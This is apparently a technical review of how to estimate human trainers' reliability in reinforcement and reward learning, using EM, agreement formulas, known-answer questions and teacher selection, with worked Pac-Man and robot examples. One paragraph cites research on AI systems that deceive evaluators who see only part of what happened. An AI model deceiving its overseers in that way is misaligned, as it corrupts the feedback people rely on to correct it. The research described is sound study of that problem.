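Reliability has a clear meaning only when there is a correct answer. The score provides one in Pac-Man, and a biopsy provides one for a suspicious region on a mammogram. Trainers who contradict that answer are wrong, even if they are the majority. Assuming one correct answer also makes better use of scarce feedback, because each trainer's judgments help to assess the others.

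The assumption is harder to defend when the answer depends partly on taste or values. Ibrahim and colleagues note that artistic evaluation, sentiment analysis and even medical diagnosis can lack a well-defined, objective truth. According to a growing body of research cited by Fleisig and colleagues, a single label per item oversimplifies many tasks and may not represent people's views fairly. For subjective questions, Jagabathula and colleagues define the truth as the majority opinion of the population. The calculations still work, but C then measures how typical someone's opinions are, so a person with minority views gets a low score however carefully they answer.

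Many tasks raise both factual questions, such as whether a household robot broke a plate, and questions of preference, such as whether the people who live there want it to work quickly or quietly. An operator can ask these separately, estimate reliability from the factual answers, and use the other answers to learn what each person wants. If the goals differ too much to combine, the operator can fit a separate reward function for each group, though each function will then be based on fewer answers.

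When one agent has to serve trainers with different goals, someone must decide how much each goal should count. Log-odds weights are a poor way to decide this because they would give trainers influence according to how often they agree with the rest of the group.

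## Telling trainer error from the agent's own error

An agent with one trainer can compare the trainer's answers only with its own. When the two differ, either could be wrong.

### One trainer and one agent

Suppose the agent has two possible actions in every state. The agent and Ana, its only trainer, each pick the action that seems better, and they pick the same one 74 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the agent could be right 90 per cent of the time and Ana 80 per cent, because they would then both be right in 72 per cent of states and both wrong in 2 per cent. Ana could also be right 90 per cent of the time and the agent 80 per cent, or the agent could always be right and Ana right 74 per cent of the time. As with two trainers, more data of the same kind would not show which explanation is correct.

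If both trainers are better than chance and make independent errors, their 74 per cent agreement means each is right at least 74 per cent of the time. A less accurate trainer would agree less often than that, even with a flawless partner. This minimum may be enough for an operator who only wants to know whether Ana is worth listening to. It doesn't hold if the errors are related, because two poor judges who make the same mistakes could agree just as often.

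The agent usually has probabilities as well as choices, but these don't resolve the ambiguity, because Ana's answers can't show whether the probabilities are *calibrated*. Suppose the agent gives each of a group of actions a probability of 0.8 of being the better one, and Ana marks 68 per cent of them as right. If the probabilities are calibrated, 80 per cent of these actions really are better, and Ana's reliability must be 0.8. If the agent is overconfident and only 70 per cent of them are better, the same answers imply a reliability of 0.95.

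Rewards can help distinguish a trainer's error from the agent's own. In a simulator, the agent can return to the same state, try each action many times and compare the total rewards. Suppose the totals vary with a standard deviation of 200 points. If one action is better by 20 points, the agent needs about 800 attempts at each before the difference reaches two standard errors. If the difference is 500 points, the penalty for meeting the ghost, the agent needs only about two attempts at each. It can therefore quickly recognise a trainer who sends it into the ghost, but it may take a long time to find out which trainer is right about which of two safe routes is quicker.

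These trials test the advice together with whatever the agent does next. Suppose Ana recommends a narrow passage that is the best route for a skilful player, and the agent keeps getting caught halfway through. The low rewards will make the passage look like a bad choice, although Ana was right and the agent's later moves caused the losses. The comparison is fair to Ana only once the agent plays the rest of the game well.

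### Using the agent's policy as the answer key

An agent that judges trainers against its current policy can mistake a correct warning for a trainer's error. Suppose the agent thinks one of two actions has a 0.8 probability of being better, and Ana correctly says "wrong" about it five times. Yamagata and colleagues start EM with the trainer's reliability, C, at 0.5, where her answers carry no information, so the first expectation step leaves the probability at 0.8. The maximisation step then counts each "wrong" as 0.2 of a correct answer, so her estimated reliability for this action drops to 0.2. In the next round, that low estimate makes her five "wrong" answers evidence that the action is right. Each one multiplies the odds by four, raising them from 4 to 1 to 4,096 to 1, and her estimated reliability falls to about 0.0002.

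If the agent had given the action a probability of 0.2, the same five answers would have moved its estimate of Ana's reliability to 0.8 and then almost to 1. The estimate depends entirely on what the agent's policy favoured before Ana answered. If the agent had known that her reliability was 0.8, her answers would have cut the action's probability from 0.8 to 0.004.

Part of the problem is that EM returns a single value for Ana's reliability. If every reliability is equally plausible beforehand, her answers have two explanations. Either the action is right and she is probably a very poor judge, or it is wrong and she is probably a very good one. A full posterior keeps both, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so her five answers don't change the agent's view of the action. But if she has already given seven correct answers and one wrong one in other states, the probability that the action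 is right falls to 0.03, and her estimated reliability rises from 0.80 to 0.86.

Averaging over many states, as Yamagata and colleagues do, also makes the estimate less extreme. If the agent is right in 80 per cent of states and Ana in 90 per cent, and each action has one verdict, the average will settle near their rate of agreement, which is again 74 per cent. This underestimates Ana's reliability, but it is above 50 per cent, so the agent will still follow her advice.

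However, the average is weighted by how often the agent visits each state. Suppose the agent spends 60 per cent of its time in a corner of the board where it is always wrong, and is always right elsewhere. It will agree with Ana on only 42 per cent of its moves, so it will treat her as slightly adversarial. Her warnings will then strengthen the mistake that keeps it in the corner.

Yamagata and colleagues' precision weights reduce the influence of early estimates, but they can be misleading later in training. The weights grow with the size of the Q-values, so a state whose two actions have values of 400 and 410 gets about 20 times the weight of a state whose actions have values of 20 and −20, although the gap between its actions is a quarter of the size. The weight also grows with the number of verdicts in a state, so five warnings about one mistake count five times as much as a single verdict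 in a similar state. The gap between the best two actions' values, relative to its uncertainty, would probably be a better guide than the size of the Q-values.

In the model by Erskine and colleagues, several trainers can overrule the agent if its policy is not too confident. Suppose the policy gives an action a probability of 0.8 and three trainers with estimated reliabilities of 0.8 call it wrong. The probability falls to 0.06, and the trainers get most of the credit. If the policy gives the action 0.999, the probability falls only to 0.94, and the trainers get most of the blame. An operator can reduce the risk of blaming trainers for the agent's error by capping the probability that the agent uses for grading. With a cap of 0.9, the three trainers would lower it to 0.12.

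### The agent as an extra rater

Another option is to treat the agent as one more rater of unknown reliability. With one more trainer, this can resolve the case where the agent and Ana agree on 74 per cent of states. Suppose Ben joins, and he agrees with the agent on 62 per cent of states and with Ana on 66 per cent. Subtracting the rate of disagreement from the rate of agreement gives 0.48 for the agent and Ana, 0.24 for the agent and Ben, and 0.32 for Ana and Ben. By the three-trainer formula, the agent's squared margin is 0.48 × 0.24 / 0.32 = 0.36, so its margin is 0.6 and its reliability is 0.8. The same formula gives a reliability of 0.9 for Ana and 0.7 for Ben. As with three trainers, the operator must assume that most of the three raters are better than chance.

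The agent is a convenient rater because it can judge every item, so it overlaps with every trainer. Its reliability changes as it learns, but it can rejudge all the stored items with its latest Q-values, so that a single current reliability applies to all its judgments. The items must include some actions that the agent rates as bad. If trainers see only the actions it rates as best, its verdict is always "right", which provides no information about the other raters.

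The agent's errors must also be independent of the trainers' errors. Erskine and colleagues make a similar assumption when they choose which actions to ask about. They assume that, given whether an action is best, the trainers' feedback is independent of the agent's experience of the environment. This is reasonable if the agent's value estimates come only from the environment's rewards, but it is false once the agent has learned from the trainers how to judge actions.

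Suppose Ben comments much more often than Ana, and the agent learns to copy his verdict in half the states. In the other half it uses its own judgement, which is right 80 per cent of the time. The agent then agrees with Ben on 81 per cent of states and with Ana on 70 per cent. The formula gives Ben a reliability of 0.85 and Ana 0.73, so the less reliable trainer gets the higher estimate because the agent learned from him. If the agent then gives Ben's advice more weight, it will copy him more often, and his estimated reliability will rise further.

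To avoid this, the agent can assess trainers with Q-values that it updates only from the environment's rewards. But the trainers still influence which actions it tries. If Ben wrongly calls an action bad and the agent stops taking it, the action's Q-value stays the same, and the agent never receives the rewards that would show he was wrong. The agent therefore needs to act against the trainers' advice sometimes, where this is safe.

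In *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Scherf, Turan and Koert tested a method that uses rewards to judge advice separately in each state. It compares the highest total reward the agent has received after following a piece of advice with the totals for other advice. It also checks whether the trainer recommends the same action each time. In a small grid world, a simulated trainer gave good advice in every state but one. When the bad advice varied at random, the agent learned faster than one whose trust in the trainer declined over time. When the trainer recommended the same wrong move every time, the method had no discernible advantage, because the trainer was perfectly consistent and the agent could only detect the mistake from its rewards after it had found something better.

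Adding signs of hesitation, such as slow answers, made learning faster in that case too. But the simulated trainer showed these signs about 95 per cent of the time when its advice was wrong, and a real trainer who is confidently mistaken would not show them.

Errors also stop being independent when the same states mislead everyone. Suppose the agent, Ana and Ben are each right 90 per cent of the time in ordinary states, but one state in ten contains a tempting move, such as a pellet in a dead end, that all three wrongly favour. Each is then right 81 per cent of the time overall, but the estimate based on their agreement, which assumes independent errors, is 91 per cent.

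If the agent then learns from its rewards that the dead end is a trap, its true reliability rises to 91 per cent. But it now disagrees with both trainers in those states, so the formula lowers its estimate of the agent's reliability to 79 per cent and leaves the trainers' at 91. A single overall reliability understates the evidence an agent has in a state where it has tried the alternatives many times, so its judgement there should count as nearly certain.

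### When a good trainer looks unreliable

Errors in the agent's model of the task can also make good trainers look unreliable. One common error, as with Advise, is to assume a single best action where there are several. On an open five-by-five grid with the goal in a corner, 16 of the other 24 squares have two equally good moves. Suppose a flawless trainer judges all four moves from each square once. A model that assumes one best move per square would count 16 of the 96 judgments as mistakes and estimate the trainer's reliability at 0.83. If a flawless trainer instead recommended moves, choosing at random between equally good ones, the recommendations would match the model's answer only two-thirds of the time.

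The agent can avoid this error by judging each action separately and counting any action as right if its value is close to the best. However, this makes each judgment less informative.

The agent's state may also leave out something that the trainer can see. Suppose it doesn't record which way the ghost is facing. Moving past the ghost is safe when it faces away, which is 60 per cent of the time, and fatal otherwise. A flawless trainer will approve the move 60 per cent of the time and reject it the rest, although the agent records the same state and action every time. The model assumes that an action is either always right or always wrong in a given state, so the trainer appears to have a reliability of 0.6.

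A second trainer can reveal that the agent's state is missing information. Two flawless trainers who watch the same moves will always agree, while two independent trainers who are each right 60 per cent of the time would agree on only 52 per cent of them. If trainers seem to contradict themselves when the agent returns to the same state but agree with each other about each particular move, the operator should look for something missing from the state.

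Sometimes the error comes from the trainer's limited view. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) models people who judge an AI system after seeing only part of what happened, and proves that their feedback can lead to failures. These people may not notice when the system is deceiving them, so they give honest but wrong judgments. Other people with the same limited view will tend to make the same mistakes.

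A reward function can also leave out something that people care about. Suppose a household robot earns reward only for speed, and its trainers object whenever it carries coffee over a laptop, which it does in a fifth of the moves they judge. Even if every trainer judges perfectly by the household's standards, an agent that has learned its reward function perfectly will estimate their reliability at 0.8, and more experience will make it more confident in that figure. The agent can therefore use rewards to tell a trainer's errors from its own only on questions that the reward function gets right.

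The trainers' agreement is again a warning that the agent itself may be wrong. Two independent trainers, each with a reliability of 0.8, would agree 68 per cent of the time, but these trainers always agree. They could still share a false belief, so the operator should ask for their reasons before changing the reward function.

### A robot without the right feature

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when a robot's model leaves out something a person cares about. The robot arm in the study assumes that people prefer low-cost movements, where the cost is a weighted sum of features such as the distance between a cup and the table. From people's demonstrations, it estimates both the weights and a number β that measures how closely the person follows them.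 β is much like a rationality coefficient that can't be negative. Its scale is otherwise arbitrary, so the paper fixes it by giving all the weight vectors the same length.

Bobu and colleagues treat a low β as a sign that the robot's features can't explain what the person is doing, although it would normally suggest that the person is careless. If the person cares about a feature that the robot lacks, no choice of weights makes the demonstration likely, and β is low for every choice.

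Twelve people guided the robot arm as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot's features were efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the correct weights and a high β. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, β was low whatever the weights, because distance from the person was not one of the features.

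In two further tests, β was misleading. In the first, which used a different starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to keep it away from the laptop, so the robot inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered. In the second, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's cost function added up the cup's distance from the table at every point along the way, so the ideal movement was to lower the cup immediately. Most people lowered it gradually, which was a natural way to follow their instructions, but the robot treated this as noise. It could not clearly identify the right feature from a single demonstration, but it could from all 12 together.

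In a user study, another 12 people corrected the arm by pushing it as it moved. When the correction concerned a feature missing from the model, a robot that estimated β ended up closer to the desired movement than one with a fixed β, but when the model included the feature, the two did not differ significantly. Participants reported less unintended learning from the robot that estimated β, but they did not rate it significantly higher on completing the task or understanding what they wanted. When a robot ignores a correction it can't explain, it avoids a wrong change but doesn't fix the original problem. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could instead stop and ask for clarification when β is low for every choice of weights.

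Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can result from either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose their movements, and that β alone doesn't show which. A high β doesn't prove that the features are right, either. With a flexible reward model, such as a neural network, some reward function will often fit a single demonstration, so the robot needs many varied demonstrations to discover that no function fits them all.

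The same ambiguity affects C, but having several trainers makes it easier to tell where the error comes from. If one trainer's estimate is low in every kind of situation, that trainer is the more likely cause. If every trainer's estimate drops in the same kind of situation, either the agent's model is missing something or the situation is hard to judge.

### Why behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes

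Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove more generally that a person's behaviour alone does not determine their reward function. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. Even if an observer knows what the person would do in every situation, every reward function remains possible, because for each one there is a planner that produces the same behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behaviour.

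Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show that opposite goals can explain the same decision. Alice has a strong hand and decides to call Bob's bet. She may want to win the money and judge from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want Bob to win and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. In practice, we could learn more by watching how she plays when she knows Bob's cards, although Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such judgements already rest on many assumptions about people.

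Choosing the simplest explanation that fits a person's behavior isn't enough to identify what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. By this measure, some absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, such as that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, or that their only goal is to do exactly what they do. We also can't use simplicity to distinguish someone who pursues a goal competently from someone who pursues the opposite goal and gets everything backwards, because reversing both the goal and the planner makes the program only slightly longer.

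They also conjecture that the explanation most people would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to describe many human biases. Their case for this is weaker than their proofs. The reasonable explanation may be very complex, but human behaviour is also very complex, and they don't show that a program shorter than that explanation could produce it. The result about opposite goals doesn't depend on the conjecture.

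The proof also applies to a single trainer whose mistakes can follow any pattern. If the trainer answers ten questions with two options each, all 1,024 possible answer keys are consistent with those answers, because each key implies a different set of mistakes. The Dawid-Skene model avoids this problem by assuming that each trainer errs at a few fixed rates. With three informative trainers, its one-coin version has only the reversed solution left to rule out, which corresponds to the person with the opposite goal who gets everything backwards.

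The agent's rewards make a larger difference. In Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, the observer sees only behaviour, but a Pac-Man agent can discover from its score that a move loses points, whatever its trainers say. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out the agent learning which trainers are right about the score. It does apply to whether people want a high score in the first place, which the agent can't learn from the score.

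### What extra assumptions can settle

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Observation alone can't supply these. *When Your AIs Deceive You* likewise notes that a system can't learn both what a person values and how they choose without further assumptions, and that a wrong assumption about how they choose can lead to wrong conclusions about what they value.

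If an observer knows how someone is biased, that person's behaviour can be more informative than a rational person's. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which a person chooses between two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward they prefer, so their behaviour doesn't reveal the preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. An observer who knows about the optimism can infer which reward the person prefers, while one who assumes rationality might conclude that the person doesn't mind falling into the hole.

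In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) measured how much such assumptions help. They simulated 12 kinds of people finding their way around grids with rewards and penalties. Some planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted, misjudged risks or gave too much weight to immediate rewards. Half of the 12 kinds also acted with random noise. The researchers trained a neural network on 8,000 demonstrations to infer both how each person planned and what rewards they were pursuing. They then calculated how much true reward an ideal planner would earn by following the inferred rewards.

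| Assumption about the person | Share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Plans in the same way on every grid | 2.6% |
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from random noise | 79.7% |
| Plans in the same way on every grid and is close to rational | 86.4% |
| Plans in the same way on every grid, with rewards known for 7,000 demonstrations | 89.5% |

Shah and colleagues built in the assumption that people are close to rational by first training the network to imitate a perfect planner, then letting it adjust to the demonstrations. A network trained without the first step inferred almost useless rewards but was better at predicting what people would do. On new grids, it correctly predicted 72.4 per cent of the actions of people who planned perfectly, compared with 63.6 per cent for the network that had first imitated the planner. (Both figures are fairly low partly because many squares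 have several equally good moves.) So an agent that predicts its trainers' answers well may still be wrong about which answers are correct.

The results may be less encouraging with real people. Each simulated person had the same bias on every grid, which Shah and colleagues describe as a very strong assumption. The neural network also made its own planning errors. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact model of their planning recovered 98.1 per cent of the maximum reward, about ten percentage points more than the network.

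*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behaviour are wrong in most applications, and examines how much of this error designers need to remove. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives exact conditions that determine which errors several common models can tolerate. It concludes that designers will never realistically eliminate all ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains. A small game is close to such a domain if its score is what people want.

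For most other tasks, the most useful guide is the version of Shah and colleagues' experiment in which the rewards were known. It did not need to assume that people were close to rational, because the network could compare their behaviour with those rewards. The equivalent for a trainer is a set of questions with known answers.

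## Collecting advice and known answers that settle the estimate

An operator can avoid many of these ambiguities by planning who answers which questions. If trainers judge some of the same items, the operator can compare the trainers. An *anchor* is evidence about the truth from outside that group of trainers. It settles questions that their agreement can't, such as whether the estimates have mistaken the reliable trainers for the unreliable ones and vice versa.

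### Deciding who judges what

At least three trainers need to judge some of the same items, so together they cover fewer items. Suppose three trainers can give 1,000 answers each. With no overlap they cover 3,000 items, but the operator learns almost nothing about their reliability. If they all judge the same items, they cover only 1,000. If they share 300 and divide the rest, they cover 2,400. When all three have a reliability of 0.8 and err independently, 300 shared items let the operator estimate each reliability with a standard error of about 0.035. That precision usually justifies losing a fifth of the coverage. A fourth trainer on the shared items would also let the operator check for shared mistakes.

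In a larger group, each trainer needs to share items with only a few others, but the pattern matters. Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues (2019), in *Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation*, study right-or-wrong questions where each worker has a single reliability. Draw a line between any two workers who share items. They prove that the data determine the reliabilities, apart from the sign, only if every connected group of workers contains a closed loop with an odd number of members. A triangle is the shortest such loop. A ring of five also works, because

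$$m_1^2=\frac{q_{12}\,q_{34}\,q_{51}}{q_{23}\,q_{45}}.$$

This formula combines the errors of five agreement rates instead of three. If all the trainers are equally good and each pair has its own set of shared items, the ring needs about 1.7 times as many items per pair as the triangle for the same precision.

Sending every item to one expert and one newcomer breaks this rule. Every loop then alternates between the two groups, so its length is even, and the reliabilities are as ambiguous as in a ring of four trainers. Sending some items to two experts fixes this. *Crowdsourcing with Sparsely Interacting Workers* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2017) notes that one odd loop is enough for a connected group. Several are safer in practice, because with only one, everyone's estimate would depend on a few agreement rates.

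All the trainers should also belong to one connected group. Two separate groups would each have their own unknown sign, and the operator would have to settle both.

Assigning items to trainers at random prevents differences between items from looking like differences between trainers. Suppose two trainers are each right on 95 per cent of easy states and 65 per cent of hard ones. If they choose their own items, and one takes 80 per cent easy states while the other takes 20 per cent, the first will be right 89 per cent of the time and the second 71 per cent. According to *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, 2013), random assignment also links workers and items tightly, which makes a joint estimate of the answers and the workers' errors more accurate. But it prevents the operator from sending the hardest states to specialists.

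It is better to scatter the shared items through the whole session than to put them all at the start. Jagabathula and colleagues describe workers who answer the first few questions carefully and the rest at random. An operator who checked only the early answers would overestimate how reliable these workers are.

Trainers should not see one another's answers, since copying makes agreement worthless as evidence. Seeing the agent's choice can also make their agreement misleading. Suppose three trainers would each be right 80 per cent of the time on their own, but each accepts the agent's choice a third of the time, and that choice is right 60 per cent of the time. They are then right on 73 per cent of items, but an estimate based on their agreement would be 78 per cent. On the items where the agent is wrong and needs their help, they are right only 53 per cent of the time.

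The operator cannot hide the agent's choice from a trainer who is coaching the agent live. Instead, the operator can save some states and ask the trainers later which action they would take. This takes extra time, and the answers come too late to help in that game.

### Known-answer questions

If the operator knows the correct answers to some questions, they can estimate a trainer's reliability as the share the trainer gets right. For a trainer at C = 0.8, 50 questions give a 95 per cent margin of error of about 11 percentage points, and 400 give about 4. The operator needs four times as many questions to halve the margin.

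Settling a reversal takes far fewer known answers. Suppose the trainers' combined verdict is right 90 per cent of the time under the correct solution, and so 10 per cent of the time under the reversed one. An operator who tests both solutions on five known answers and keeps the one that gets most of them right will choose correctly 99 per cent of the time. If the combined verdict is right only 60 per cent of the time, reaching the same confidence takes about 130 known answers.

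An operator who instead assumes that the average margin is positive may need a lot of data. In Bonald and Combes's analysis, halving that margin quadruples the number of items needed to recover the sign.

Every known-answer question uses up time that the trainer could have spent on a new one. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler worked out the best balance for numerical estimates, such as prices, in which each worker has a personal bias. If a worker answers ℓ questions and k of them have known answers, the average squared error of the combined estimates is proportional to

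$$\frac{1+1/k}{\ell-k}.$$

The best k is close to the square root of ℓ. When ℓ is 100 questions, the best k is 9, and using 1 or 50 instead would make the error about 65 per cent larger.

That result applies when the operator scores workers only on the known answers. A joint fit also uses the other questions, so it needs fewer known answers if its model is right. When Liu, Steyvers and Ihler used a joint fit that wrongly ignored the workers' biases, the best share of known answers rose to almost half. Even then, the joint fit did worse than scoring the workers on known answers alone.

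The square-root rule is meant to produce good combined answers, and it leaves each trainer's score imprecise. A trainer who answers 400 questions would get 20 with known answers, which gives a margin of error of about 18 points at C = 0.8. An operator deciding whether to keep a particular trainer needs more questions with known answers.

Known answers can also reveal mistakes that everyone shares, which can't be found by comparing people's answers with each other. In one of the real data sets in the same paper, 155 students estimated the prices of 80 household items, and all tended to guess too low.

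### Choosing questions that represent the task

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend testing annotators with a few tens of questions, up to a hundred, that have clear answers and the same format as the rest. They tried this with 90 people who compared responses from language models. Some test questions were ordinary comparisons with clear answers, while others contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The difference in accuracy on the remaining questions between people who got every test question right and people who missed at least one was larger when the test questions looked ordinary.

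To find clear questions, they use a reward model, a program that predicts which response people will prefer, and pick the comparisons it is most certain about. Among the tenth of its predictions that were most certain, more than 90 per cent matched people's choices in most of the six data sets they examined. This is a good way to catch people who aren't paying attention, but it selects easy questions. A trainer who is right on 95 per cent of easy states and 60 per cent of hard ones would score 95 per cent on such a test, even if half the real questions were hard. The method also stops being an independent check if the reward model learned from the same trainers.

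To measure each trainer's reliability, the operator should first draw states at random from those the agent visits, then find the correct answer for each, even when that takes a lot of work. In a simulator, telling nearly equal actions apart can take hundreds of trials, but an operator who drops those states tests the trainers only on easier ones.

Rare but dangerous states need extra questions. If the agent spends a tenth of its time near the ghost, only about ten of a hundred randomly chosen questions will cover those states. For a trainer who is right 60 per cent of the time there, ten questions leave a margin of error of 30 percentage points, and 50 reduce it to 14. The operator can then report reliability near the ghost separately, or average it with reliability in the other states, weighting each group by how often it occurs.

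Trainers may learn to recognise the test questions. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021) warns that when a large batch of tasks contains only a few test questions, workers can identify them collectively and answer them more carefully. Reusing a small pool of test questions causes the same problem, according to *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021). The operator therefore has to keep paying for new questions.

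The known answers can be wrong as well. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on a system that writes image captions, required workers to get at least 70 per cent of the test questions right. It revised or removed test questions that workers consistently missed, and added questions on which all three annotators had agreed. Adding those questions is convenient but partly circular, because a mistake that all three shared would become a "known" answer and count against anyone who avoided it.

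A pass mark also needs enough questions to separate reliable trainers from guessers. With ten two-answer questions, a pass mark of 70 per cent would reject 12 per cent of trainers whose reliability is 0.8 and accept 17 per cent of those who guess.

### Judging feedback by the total reward

An agent that receives rewards can also use them to judge how reliable feedback is. The REPaIR method, from *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020), does this using the total reward of each episode. For every state-action pair with feedback, the agent remembers the highest total from any episode that included it. It then rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The rescaled total is the agent's trust in a "right" for that pair, and one minus that total is its trust in a "wrong". The agent keeps feedback with high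 trust, reverses feedback with very low trust and discards the rest.

Suppose the remembered totals range from −60 to 90, and a certain move once appeared in an episode that earned 75. Its rescaled total is 0.9, so a "right" for that move gets a trust of 0.9 and a "wrong" gets 0.1. With the thresholds the researchers used for Advise, the agent would keep the "right" and discard the "wrong".

Using the best total instead of the average protects a trainer who recommends a good move that the agent then wastes, because the agent needs to follow the move with good play only once to see its value. However, a mistake that the agent can undo barely lowers the best total. In the main simulation, an agent puts four objects in one bin and two in another. It loses 1 point per move and earns 100 for stopping when the bins are right. A perfect episode earns 94, and one in which the agent adds an extra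 object and takes it out again earns 92. After such an episode, a trainer who correctly calls the extra move wrong gets a trust of about 0.02 or less, and with the Advise thresholds the agent treats that "wrong" as a "right".

Delayed rewards cause a different problem early in training. Stopping with the wrong contents loses the agent 10 points, so until it first succeeds, its best possible total comes from giving up immediately. REPaIR would then reverse a trainer's correct criticism of giving up. Once the agent succeeds, the scale changes and the same criticism gets much more trust.

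Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to Advise and to two versions of TAMER, a method that learns to predict a trainer's feedback. They ran each combination at one fixed trust setting and compared it with the original method at ten settings, varying the share of states with correct feedback from 0 to 100 per cent. When feedback was correct in 40 per cent of states, Advise with REPaIR beat Advise alone at all ten settings. When feedback was always correct, TAMER with REPaIR did worse than TAMER alone at half the settings for one version and 60 per cent for the other. Advise with REPaIR still beat Advise alone at 60 per cent of the settings, but half of the ten settings put C below 0.5 and therefore treated correct feedback as reversed.

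Another experiment used a robot arm that had to grasp a cup, with feedback from a camera that the arm sometimes blocked. The area under the learning curve was 1,788 with REPaIR and 1,680 with Advise at C = 0.8. With only five runs of each method, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.44).

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues state that REPaIR requires a correct reward function. If the function omits something people care about, REPaIR will reverse or discard accurate feedback about it. The method also judges individual pieces of feedback without estimating each trainer's reliability. An operator could average the trust it assigns to each trainer's answers, but this would favor a trainer who happened to comment on successful episodes.

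### A trusted trainer and repeated questions

Without known answers or good rewards, the operator can decide to trust one trainer, say Ana. If the operator knows Ana's reliability, they can score everyone who shares enough items with her by their agreement with her. Two trainers are then enough, and the odd loops no longer matter. Assuming only that Ana is better than chance settles the sign but not the rest of the estimate.

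The estimates then depend on how accurately the operator has judged Ana's reliability. If the operator treats her as flawless but she is right only 90 per cent of the time, an equally reliable independent trainer will score 0.82, while a trainer who learned the task from Ana and repeats all her mistakes will get a perfect score. Testing Ana herself on known answers is worthwhile, because any error in her score affects everyone else's.

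Repeated questions can supplement known answers, though they test only whether people agree with themselves. *Telepresence Video Quality Assessment* (2022) used both checks when people rated video calls. Five videos in the first half of the session already had reliable ratings from a pilot study, and five others appeared again in the second half.

Low consistency on repeated questions limits how accurate a trainer can be. A trainer who repeats their answer to a two-answer question only 68 per cent of the time can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, assuming that their accuracy didn't change and that they answered afresh each time. If they remembered their first answer, they would look more consistent than they are.

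### Choosing whom to ask

Once the operator has estimated the trainers' reliabilities, the agent can use them to decide whom to ask. When trainers give right-or-wrong verdicts and each has a single known C, the trainer whose C is furthest from 0.5 is always the most informative, but for comparisons the best choice may be someone who makes more mistakes.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) explains why. A perfectly rational trainer always picks the better behaviour, whether the reward gap is 1 or 3. A trainer with a rationality coefficient of 0.5 picks it 62 per cent of the time when the gap is 1 and 82 per cent when it is 3. The size of the gap can therefore be estimated from how often the second trainer errs, whereas the first trainer's answers show only which behaviour is better.

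Their algorithm keeps a probability distribution over possible reward functions. For each comparison, it calculates how much each trainer's answer can be expected to reduce the error, then asks the trainer with the largest expected reduction. They tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 trainers whose coefficients ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 comparisons, repeated with 100 different reward functions, it learned more accurately than always asking the most rational trainer or choosing one at random. It usually started with the more rational trainers and moved to noisier ones once it knew which restaurants were better and needed to learn by how much.

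Barnett and colleagues assume that the agent already knows every coefficient, so the overlap and anchors have to come first.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) adds the decision of when to ask. In its model, the agent chooses at each step between acting and asking a trainer to compare two items. Acting earns a reward that the agent can't see, while asking uses up a turn and may carry a fee. The agent plans several steps ahead, weighing what it would learn by asking against what it would give up.

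In the main example, the agent recommends conferences to a student and can ask three professors which types of paper are more relevant. The professors' coefficients are 0, 0.01 and 50. Over 25 runs of 1,000 steps on each of 20 problems, the planning agent earned the highest average reward and learned the papers' values most accurately. When it could decide when to ask but the professor was picked at random, it earned less and typically failed to identify the best conference.

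The comparison with a random professor is good evidence that it helps to choose whom to ask, although random choice was at an unusual disadvantage because one professor in three was guessing. The comparison with simpler methods is weaker evidence, because those methods learned only from the professor at 0.01. In the paper's sample problem, that professor would pick the better type only 52 per cent of the time, even for the largest gap.

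Freedman and colleagues suggest that the professor with a coefficient of 0.01 may sometimes be more informative than the one at 50, because mistakes reveal the size of a gap. But too much noise makes a gap hard to measure. At 0.01, it would take about 40,000 answers to measure a gap to within about one point, while at 0.3, measuring a gap of 3 that precisely would take about 54.

The method was also applied to a simulated vaccine trial in which the "trainers" were COVID-19 tests of different accuracy and price. An agent that gave vaccines at random and never tested anyone earned slightly more reward than the planning agent, but it never found out which vaccine was best. If the operator wants to know which vaccine is best at the end of the trial, the agent's objective has to include the value of that knowledge.

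When the trainers' coefficients are unknown, Freedman and colleagues estimate the ratios between them from all the trainers' answers about one shared pair. In 100 simulations of two trainers with coefficients of 0.01 and 1, the mean squared error was 0.061. They call this accurate, but it means a typical error of about 0.25, a quarter of the better trainer's coefficient.

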